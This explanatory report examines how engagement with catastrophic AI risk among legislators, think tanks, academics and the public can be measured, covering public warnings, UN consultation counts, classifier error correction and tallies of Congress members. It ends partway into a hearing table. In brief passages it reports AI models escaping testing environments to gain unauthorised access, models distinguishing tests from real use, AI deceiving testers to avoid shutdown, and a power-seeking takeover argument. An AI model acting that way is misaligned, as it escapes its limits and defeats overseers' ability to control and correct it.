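# Has the response to frontier AI risk been adequate? Measuring the engagement of legislators, think tanks, academics and the public

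## What does it mean to say that society has or has not responded to AI risk?

Since 2023, many of the people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence have warned publicly that it could kill people on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Some add that the institutions meant to deal with such dangers have barely begun to examine this one. Other scholars think the danger has already received more of governments' time and donors' money than the arguments for it deserve. The disagreement is partly about the technology, but much of it is about what legislators, think tanks, academics and ordinary citizens have said and done, and whether that adds up to a response.

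### The risk in question

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry.

Most of the harm that AI causes or might cause falls well short of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, covers scams, fabricated answers, job losses and loneliness among users of companion apps, as well as more serious dangers. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent disempowerment. For example, an engineered plague that killed a hundred million people would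 be catastrophic but not existential.

Such a catastrophe could result from misuse. A person who wants to do great harm may lack the skill, and a capable model can supply it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems can already provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds such people back.

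It could also come about through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Because this requires no malicious person, many newcomers find it far-fetched, and its proponents spell out the argument in steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version, due to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Systems with the goals people intend them to have ("aligned" systems) will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive enough to use. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people, since power helps with almost any goal. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole is powerless, which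 will be an existential catastrophe. Refuting any one of these steps is enough to defeat the argument, because the conclusion depends on all of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which relied on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant ways and had become more likely to tell a test from real use. Later events have cast some doubt on that conclusion. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring.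 People could still stop the models, so this was not loss of control in the full sense.

Two other terms, AGI and superintelligence, come up constantly. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes this more precise by comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and scoring them from 0% to 100%. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans. Usage varies even within a single campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". Neither AGI nor superintelligence is necessary for a catastrophe through misuse, so a legislator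 who worries about engineered pandemics may never use either term.

### The public warnings

Three warnings mark the period, and they differ in what they asked people to accept.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center's *Statement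 on AI Risk* also lists Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives.

The next statement, published on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the count later passed 71,000. Signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The organisers' lists of notable names include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the three chief executives who signed the 2023 statement. A person could consistently sign the 2023 statement and refuse to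 sign this one. Even signatories interpret it differently. In Hardin's release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he thought neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks shared the post with a long endorsement, and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had left two months before his shares vested. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

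Coxon's message was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not. The question matters to anyone who uses public attention to measure something else, because much the same warning can go unnoticed in one year and fill the news in another.

### Two complaints that do not quite meet

In the summer of 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argued that institutions have hardly engaged with AI risk. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* he estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and he thinks this is the main reason they aren't worried. The figure is an impression from his own meetings, and he warns that he has an interest, since his think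 tank exists to hold such conversations.

Thorstad sees an unprecedented level of concern in the same years. He points to the international summit that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened in 2023, the more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed largely with existential risk in mind. He argues that this much interest needs an equally strong argument to support it, and he does not think the power-seeking argument is strong enough. The fact that something would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent would do anything to get it, just as Thorstad finds money useful but does not rob banks.

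Segerie and Thorstad could both be right about the facts, since a summit, a large gift and a state bill can all happen while most ministers and members of parliament have never discussed AI risk. They disagree about how large the risk is, but they also mean different things by "response". Segerie is concerned with what share of all the people who matter hold particular beliefs, while Thorstad lists prominent events and compares them with the quality of the reasoning behind them.

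### Attention, concern, remedies, action

The word "response" covers at least four things. Attention is how much of a person's or a body's output (speeches, papers, bills) is about the risk, whatever view it takes. Concern is the belief that the risk is serious, whether or not anyone voices it. A position on remedies is a view about what to do. Action is what people do with the powers they have, such as introducing a bill, voting for it, funding research or enforcing a rule. Engagement is a looser term for any observable dealing with the risk, from a passing mention to years of work. It includes attention and action, but it includes concern only when people show it in what they say or do.

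A legislator can take AI risk seriously and still oppose laws meant to reduce it. A hypothetical senator might fear loss of control but vote against every AI safety bill because she thinks a law written this year would fix the wrong rules in place for a decade and slow careful developers more than careless ones. Her votes would look the same as those of a colleague who regards the whole subject as science fiction. The American policy analyst Dean Ball holds a position close to hers. By Segerie's account, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty action would lock in mistakes, and trusts the US government too little to want more than light regulation. Segerie adds that Ball also thinks disaster is unlikely, which makes him an imperfect example, since a person's view of remedies usually depends partly on how likely they think the catastrophe is.

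A representative who does not believe in the risk at all could still vote for a safety bill because it protects whistleblowers and her voters distrust technology companies. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes a similar case from the week of Coxon's resignation. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, thought that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but supported a special committee on AI because it would spare their own staff from having to learn the subject.

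Attention can be just as misleading a measure. A member who brings up human extinction at every hearing to mock the idea would score high on any count of mentions. A member who has read the arguments and finds them frightening, but keeps quiet for fear of looking foolish, would score zero, as would one who has never heard of them. Counting speeches can't show whether silence usually reflects worry, dismissal or never having discussed the subject. Private worry does exist, if Coxon's account is accurate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that many AI executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private.

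A member of Congress who gives fiery speeches for a strict licensing law but has never introduced one may be a hypocrite, but may equally lack the votes. Failing to pass a law reveals little about a legislator's beliefs if they don't have the votes to pass anything. In September 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers, many Democrats told Solender that they would take up AI if they won a majority.

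People who want action on AI risk differ widely on what it should be. Lieu was promoting a bill to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who introduced that bill with him, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether. It would be a mistake to count Moran as unconcerned because he would not join Sanders.

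Campaigners tend to arrange all this as a ladder. Segerie's has four rungs: knowing that serious people see a big problem, being convinced of it, pushing for safety, and pushing for it even when that requires sacrifice. The ladder makes sense as a plan for persuading one minister at a time, but it is flawed as a description of a legislature because it assumes that belief comes before action. The Democrat who wanted a special committee had not first been convinced of the problem.

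Concern also has more than one part, because people can judge a catastrophe unlikely and still think preventing it should be a priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of the audience at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. They were also asked whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed with the sentence, but only 57% put the probability at 40% or more. The audience had chosen to hear Soares, a co-author of the study, talk about a book he co-wrote called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,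 so these percentages can't be generalized to the public. The gap between them is still useful, because it reflects two different judgments. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% can consistently call reducing it a global priority, much as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect.

### Whose response

Studies of engagement usually look at legislators, think tanks and academics. Legislators make the rules, but they seldom write them from scratch, and think tanks supply many of the options they choose from. Academics are supposed to test the claims everyone else relies on, and this work counts as attention even when they reject a claim. Thorstad, for example, examines existential risk at length in his paper and finds a leading argument for it unconvincing. All three groups publish much of what they do, so researchers can count it. The public makes no rules, but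 voters who care about an issue can make it politically risky to ignore.

Segerie would include more people. He argues that a law is only as good as the adviser who drafts it and the office that enforces it, and that a president's views are roughly the average of what the people around him think. He therefore includes parliamentary staff, cabinet advisers and leading journalists, few of whom leave a searchable record. Companies also fall outside the usual three groups, although they have taken some of the most concrete steps so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A country's regulators or companies may have done a good deal even if its parliament has done nothing, and a legislature may pass a strict law that no office enforces.

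## How can engagement with a risk be measured?

Researchers usually measure engagement by counting texts. They collect speeches, papers or letters, decide which ones deal with the risk, and report the share that do. Every step involves a choice. In 2026, two people who had analysed the same 1,534 documents published shares that differed by more than a factor of ten, though neither had made an arithmetic error.

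### From a collection of texts to a percentage

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, carried out the full procedure on an unusually large scale, gathering 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They studied what politicians say about AI and jobs, a subject that, like catastrophic risk, is rare in parliamentary debate and so raises the same difficulties. They could only use parliaments whose official records separate one speech from the next, so the results may not hold for other parliaments.

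The mentions then had to be compared with a total. Speeches that mention AI or automation rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of those speeches that were about AI and work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from about 0.2% to about 0.6% of all speeches. Someone could cite the threefold rise as evidence that parliaments had begun to pay attention, or the 0.6% as evidence that they still had not.

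A smaller study shows how much the choice of denominator can change a single measurement. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Only 74 were about AI, and 11 of those had long-term risk as part of their main argument. That is 15% of the articles about AI but 3% of the articles that mention it. No politician wrote any of the 11. One mathematician wrote four of them, so counting people instead of articles would give a different result again. Some researchers count people, for example the members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control.

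The next step is to define the topic, and the definition often determines the result. Bruinsma and colleagues put hypothetical scenarios and existential threats together under "long-term risk", so their 11 articles are not necessarily about extinction. AI safety research had no accepted definition, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defined it as research that helps AI systems do what people intend with few harmful side effects. Staff tested the definition on articles, revised it several times, and then trained a classifier (any person or program that sorts texts into categories) to imitate their decisions. A paper on biased lending software counts under this definition, but a paper on a treaty to prevent loss of control probably does not, because the definition usually excludes public policy research. ETO warns that the definition is deliberately broad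 and that people worried about longer-term dangers may have a different body of work in mind.

Chueri and Törnberg sorted speeches in two stages. They first searched for a long list of words in many languages, which gave them 19,411 speeches. They kept this search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any that the search had missed. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify which speeches were about AI and work, which left 5,317. They gave the model the text of each speech and the coding instructions, but not the speaker's party or the hypotheses.

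Finally, a person has to check the classifier's work. The study's lead human coder read 538 speeches without relying on the model's answers. The coder agreed with 96.9% of the model's "relevant" labels (its precision), and the model found 95.7% of the speeches the coder considered relevant (its recall). A second coder agreed with the model on 85.8% of 190 speeches that the researchers had picked for their difficulty. These are good results, although the recall of the whole procedure is probably lower than 95.7%, since the model never received the speeches that the word search had missed.

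### One consultation, several answers

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals before the meeting, the South African news site IT-Online reported. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society was the largest group.

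Segerie's team at CeSIA collected 1,534 of these submissions and searched them for exact strings of text. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* presents the results as evidence that almost nobody talks about existential risk, even among organisations that care enough about AI governance to write to the UN. A commenter objected that many submissions discuss the subject in other words, and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every submission for loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar concerns. Segerie replied that loss of control and existential risk are not the same thing. Using another model, Claude Opus, he re-examined 64 submissions that his team's software had tagged under "AI pursuing its own goals".

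| Submissions | Share of 1,534 | Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 518 | 34% | Search for "cyber" | How many use any word containing "cyber"? |
| 32 | 2% | Search for biorisk | How many use the vocabulary of biological risk? |
| 15 | 1% | Search for "superintelligence" | How many use this term? |
| 15 | 1% | Search for "artificial general intelligence" | How many spell out this term? |
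| 1 | 0.1% | Search for "takeover" | How many use this one word? |
| 108 | 7% | Language model reads everything | How many raise loss of control, in whatever words? |
| About 9 | 0.6% | Rereading of 64 tagged submissions | How many of the 64 go as far as extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence? |

The "takeover" figure is the most striking but the least informative, because an exact search for that word misses "take over", "loss of control" and other descriptions of the same idea. For example, the commenter extracted a sentence from the submission by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI. The sentence is about AI systems that act in ways their developers cannot predict or correct, but it contains none of the search terms. The African Union's submission describes AI that deceives its testers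 to avoid being shut down.

The commenter's figure of 108 has the opposite weakness, because a generous reader can take a sentence that only hints at loss of control to be about it. In one of the quotes, South Korea's AI Safety Institute wrote that beyond a certain level of capability, it may be too late for regulation to reduce some risks. That could equally be about loss of control or engineered pathogens.

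Segerie's count of nine is reasonable for submissions about existential risk from AI with its own goals, but it is probably too low for existential risk from AI in general. He looked for existential language only in submissions that his software had already tagged, so he would have missed any that the software overlooked. The tag also excludes misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a plague that ends civilisation, because the AI would have no goals of its own.

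The nearest estimate for catastrophic risk, covering both loss of control and misuse, adds the 32 submissions on biorisk to the commenter's 108. If both counts are right, the total is at most 140, or 9%, and lower if some submissions are in both counts. Segerie has since added the 7% to his post in a footnote, while keeping his claim that explicit mentions of existential risk are below 1%. Both statements can be true, but neither supports a claim about NGOs in particular, because the 1,534 also include governments, which Segerie's heading for these figures leaves out.

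The consultation form may have reduced the number of responses that raised catastrophic risk. *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (Bryson, 2026) reproduces the questions, nearly all of which had a 300-word limit. One asked people to choose their priorities from a fixed list of themes, which the OECD's reply (2026) shows came from a General Assembly resolution. The United Nations later grouped the themes into four clusters: opportunities, unequal access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. None of them mentions catastrophic risk. People could raise it under safety or in answer to a question about issues missing from the list, but most of the form asked about other things, so someone who feared extinction might reasonably have used their 300 words to discuss how the meeting should work.

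### Why rare topics are hard to count

Even a good classifier can badly exaggerate a rare topic. Its sensitivity (another name for recall) is the share of relevant texts that it flags. Its specificity is the share of irrelevant texts that it correctly leaves out. If *p* is the true share of relevant texts, then:

reported share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term of the sum is the relevant texts that the classifier finds, and the second is false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the UN submissions discuss extinction, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The classifier finds 14 of the roughly 15 relevant submissions, but it also wrongly flags 76 (5%) of the other 1,519. It therefore reports 90 submissions, or 5.9% of the total, and about five in six of those are mistakes.

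*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, for any given pair of error rates, the reported share is too high when a topic's true share is below a crossover point and too low when it is above. The crossover for the classifier in this example is one-third, so it would overstate the share of any topic that appears in fewer than a third of the texts.

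Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards to the true share. The formula is known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models:

*p* = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.0085 divided by 0.85, which gives the original 1%. Such corrections can change published results substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to search British police logs for signs of mental ill health. The model flagged these signs in 29.4% of incidents, but adjusting for its known errors lowered the estimate to 22.9%, plus or minus about four percentage points.

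The correction is much less reliable when the topic is rare, because the result then depends almost entirely on the exact specificity. If the classifier's specificity were 96% instead of 95%, the same reported share would imply a true share of 2.2%, more than double the share implied at 95%. If it were 94%, the formula would give a negative number. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would require checking about 1,800 irrelevant texts by hand, which is more than the UN received in total. In practice, checks are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and estimated its specificity from 94 pairs, three of which the model got wrong.

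It helps to narrow a collection with a word search before classifying it, as Chueri and Törnberg did. Their validation figures imply that the model wrongly accepted about 1.3% of irrelevant speeches. At that rate, it would have produced about 20,000 false alarms across all 1.5 million speeches, compared with about 5,000 real cases, though the true number would have been lower because most speeches about farming or pensions are easy to rule out. The search raised the share of relevant speeches from about 0.35% to 27%, high enough that a few false alarms do little harm. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, likewise applies the correction only to reports that an initial search had picked out, 78% of which were relevant. It warns that a corrected count is meaningless when the true share is near one in a thousand.

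The commenter on Segerie's post gave no error rates for the 108 flagged submissions. If the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, they would correspond to about 37 real ones, but with a specificity of 99% the figure would be about 104. No formula is needed here, because a person can check all 108, and the quotes that the commenter had the model extract make this much quicker. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same safeguard in its analysis of 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection online, providing a verbatim quote for every topic label. Quotes help readers spot false alarms, but checking for relevant submissions that the model missed requires someone to read a random sample of those it did not flag.

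Searches for a single word, by contrast, tend to raise few false alarms but miss a great deal. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a similar problem in a language model that looks for faults in automated customer transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present, and it reported none in one batch. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a detector gives almost no information about the true rate. The same applies to the single occurrence of "takeover" in 1,534 submissions.

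### Can a language model do the reading?

All of this assumes that a text either deals with the risk or does not, and that a careful reader can tell. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested how far that is true for political texts. The three researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, then they and 13 language models coded the texts using the same written instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

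Much of what looks like error by the reader comes from vagueness in the question. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61, and their agreement with all but the oldest model ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, people's average agreement with one another was 0.28, and their agreement with the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. People and models also had difficulty with the same texts. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one of the harder tasks, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

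This is good evidence that recent models can replace careful human coders for this kind of work. The change has been quick. In 2024, Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried a small model on their Swedish articles, found its judgments about risk unreliable, and did the reading themselves. People and models could still agree on a misreading, however, and the rate of agreement can be misleadingly high when the topic is rare. In four of the 14 studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders in those studies gave the same answer more than 85% of the time but scored below 0.45, because they mostly agreed about texts that plainly had nothing to do with the topic.

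Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous despite clear instructions. The researcher counts every ambiguous text as irrelevant to get the lower figure and as relevant to get the upper one. If nine UN submissions were plainly about existential risk and another 99 were open to either reading, the researcher would report a share between 0.6% and 7%. A range is harder to quote than a single number, but it would have prevented most of the argument between Segerie and the commenter.

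Keyword counts are still useful because they take little effort, anyone can repeat them exactly, and they show well whether a particular word is spreading. Nakamura and colleagues point out that this reliability usually comes with lower validity, because counting a word is seldom the same as measuring the idea.

### Surveys, meetings and money

Surveys can measure beliefs that people never express in speeches, and repeating a question in the same words every year makes the answers comparable over time. But the answers depend heavily on the question, as the gap between priority and probability in the Harvard survey showed. People also express far more worry about AI when asked about it directly than when asked to name the country's most important problem. The open question measures salience, which is how readily people name an issue unprompted. Surveys work poorly for the few hundred people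 at the top of governments, who have little time for questionnaires and good reasons to be careful with their answers.

Counts of staff, money and meetings show how much effort people are putting in. Segerie cites a tally by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The tally is useful evidence of who has access to officials, but it doesn't show whether they discussed catastrophic risk. An AI company's meeting might have been about engineered pandemics and a charity's about copyright.

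Comparisons between fields are harder still. Segerie compares roughly 45 non-technical AI safety organisations, with about 500 people in total, with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations admitted as observers to the UN climate talks. He concedes that the comparison is loose, since the climate list includes organisations of every kind, including industry groups. The gap is probably real, but these figures don't reliably measure its size.

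### Ladders of commitment

In a percentage, a passing remark and ten years of work each count as one mention. Graded scales are meant to fix this by assigning each person a level of engagement. Segerie's scale has four levels, from Level 0 (knowing that serious people see a big problem) to Level 3 (pushing for safety even if it means some sacrifice or acting alone). A commenter under the name Mass_Driver found the levels unevenly spaced and proposed eight, which Segerie welcomed.

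| Eight-level ladder | Meaning | Nearest level on Segerie's ladder | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Clueless | Has not heard of existential risk from AI | None | Interviews, surveys |
| 1 Uninterested | Knows the idea, but not that serious people hold it | None | Interviews, surveys |
| 2 Interested | Knows that serious people see a big problem | 0 | Interviews, surveys |
| 3 Privately concerned | Agrees in private | 1 | Confidential conversations |
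| 4 Publicly concerned | Has said so on the record | 1 | Speeches, signed statements |
| 5 Active | Has taken at least one step to reduce the risk | 2 | Bills, votes, hearings |
| 6 Committed | Pushes regularly, even at significant cost | 3 | A record over several years |
| 7 Champion | Persuades or directs other politicians | None | Colleagues' accounts |

The longer ladder measures engagement better, mainly because it separates private from public concern. It also covers people below Segerie's Level 0, where he places at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums. Some of them have never heard the idea and others have heard it only as science fiction, and the two groups would need different conversations to change their minds. The ladders define "champion" differently, as someone who makes sacrifices (Segerie) or someone who gets others involved (Mass_Driver),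 so anyone comparing their figures needs to be careful.

Neither ladder has a place for people who have studied the arguments and rejected them. Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist who published her UN submission, clearly knows that serious people see a big problem. That puts her at "Interested" on the longer ladder, although she hoped the meeting would produce "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". The ladders also mix concern with a position on remedies, so a senator who fears loss of control but opposes every bill would never rise above "Publicly concerned". Scoring belief, public statements and action separately would be more accurate, although the result would be harder to present simply.

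### What public records leave out

Some engagement leaves no public trace. Segerie says that CeSIA was, to his knowledge, the first organisation to brief three major international institutions on loss of control, but the briefings were private and he can't publicly name the institutions. A count of those institutions' publications would not show the briefings. Engagement can also be overestimated. Segerie says colleagues assured him that an institution was "already covered", but this meant only that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

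Other engagement is public but indirect. More than 200 of the UN submissions call for "red lines", meaning limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Some organisations use the term to talk about catastrophe without using the word, which advocates sometimes avoid on purpose. But CeSIA's own red lines cover child safety and harmful manipulation as well as biological weapons. Counting all these submissions as engagement with catastrophic risk would raise the share to at least 13%, but a researcher couldn't tell how much of the increase reflected real engagement with that risk.

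Mentions that reject the risk cause the reverse problem. Any search for "existential" would count Bryson's submission, which is correct for measuring attention but would overstate concern. The commenter's model classified fewer than 1% of the UN submissions as raising loss of control in a sceptical or neutral way, so such cases would barely have changed the result there. They could matter much more in a parliament, where members often bring up an idea to attack it.

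A count of mentions can hide differences in what texts say about a risk, so a study should record what each text says separately from whether it mentions the risk. Chueri and Törnberg did this for speeches on AI and work, noting whether each one described a threat or an opportunity and, separately, what it proposed to do. Party families differed only modestly in how often they raised the subject, but among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat to workers, compared with around a third of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties.

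## How much do legislators talk about catastrophic AI risk?

By mid-2026, 40 of the 535 members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie gives these figures in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, relying on a tracker from the AI Policy Network, which urges Congress to prepare for very advanced AI.

The count leaves out members who worry only about misuse, such as engineered pandemics, but the bar for inclusion is otherwise low. A member who wants the United States to build AGI before China does can count alongside one who fears extinction, and someone who mentioned AGI once in 2023 counts as much as someone who has raised it every month since. Segerie takes such remarks as evidence only of the two lowest levels on his ladder. He counts about three members at the top: senators Josh Hawley, Richard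 Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders.

### How fast is the number growing?

Segerie also writes that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months, which cannot be right for the period he describes. If a handful means five, reaching 40 takes three doublings. Early 2023 to mid-2026 is about 41 months, so each doubling took nearly 14 months. At one doubling every 5.5 months, five members would have become almost 880, more than the 535 members of Congress. Even starting from a single member, the doubling time would be 7.7 months.

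The faster rate could hold for a shorter period. If the count had stayed at five until early 2025 and then doubled every 5.5 months, it would have reached 40 on time. Something like this may have happened, since members talked about AGI much more openly in 2025 than before. But Segerie gives early 2023 as the starting point. He also says in a footnote that he wishes the trend were as solid as the one for AI capabilities measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

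Two points can't show that the growth is exponential. One new member every five weeks since early 2023 would have produced the same 40. If the number doubled every 5.5 months, all of Congress would have discussed the subject by early 2028. The date would be late 2030 if the number doubled every 14 months, and in the 2070s if it grew by one member every five weeks. None of these is a sensible forecast, because some members may never take an interest and others will leave office.

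The two doubling times imply about 77 and 52 members respectively in December 2026, so a recount then would help to distinguish them. However, a high count would not show that the earlier trend had been fast, because it would also include the effect of Coxon's resignation in September, after which Solender described a Congress "gripped by AI panic".

### Scoring every member

Some time after September 2025, an independent analyst tried to cover all of Congress for a few hundred dollars. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, scored how seriously the member took the prospect of AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far China dominated their views. The instructions defined existential risk as a danger to humanity, not just to the United States. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played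 no part in a member's views on AI, 50 that it was one reason among others, and 100 that it was the only reason.

The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members of Congress (28%), who had apparently said little about any aspect of AI, let alone catastrophic risk. Most of the rest discussed AI in relation to China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to discuss it only in that context.

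The analyst concluded that roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, and named 21: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders, an independent. Seven of them, including six Republicans, worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. That leaves at most 14 members, under 3% of Congress, who had shown some concern about catastrophe. Taking AGI seriously had no clear relation to ideology, but most of those who scored highest on existential risk were Democrats.

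Some of these members have evidently thought about the subject for themselves. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, compares the development of AI to evolution and points out that many living things have evolved to deceive. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is taking a master's degree in machine learning, argues that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is too large to ignore. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, is more concerned about people who might use AI to create new pandemics.

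The analyst warns that the scores are noisy. For example, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, is quoted comparing AI in importance to the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency, and Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is quoted calling AI one of the most consequential technologies of the century. Neither quote mentions AGI, and a stricter reader would probably have left both men out. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is on the list because of a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause extinction. The analyst compared many of the quotes with the originals and found few errors. That check guards against invented statements but doesn't show how many real ones the search missed. Because the list and the AI Policy Network's tracker follow different rules, the difference between 21 and 40 is not evidence of growth.

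For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (June 2026), the journalist Anusha Mathur searched for public statements and bills and found enough to classify 256 members. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

The members Mathur classified as "critical" of AI were not necessarily worried about catastrophe. A member could be labeled critical for defending the right of states to regulate AI or, like Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, for warning that the executive branch could use it to violate Americans' privacy. Mathur wrote to all members to check her classifications, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very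 positive rather than mixed. If some Democrats are this nervous about being seen as mildly critical of AI, public statements may well understate private worry about extinction, although Mathur did not ask about that.

### Fourteen members at one hearing

Scores and labels give little sense of what members say. A better source is the transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a 100-minute hearing about competition with China that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on June 25, 2025. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall, who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sixteen members attended and 14 spoke.

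| Member | Main subjects | AGI, superintelligence or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
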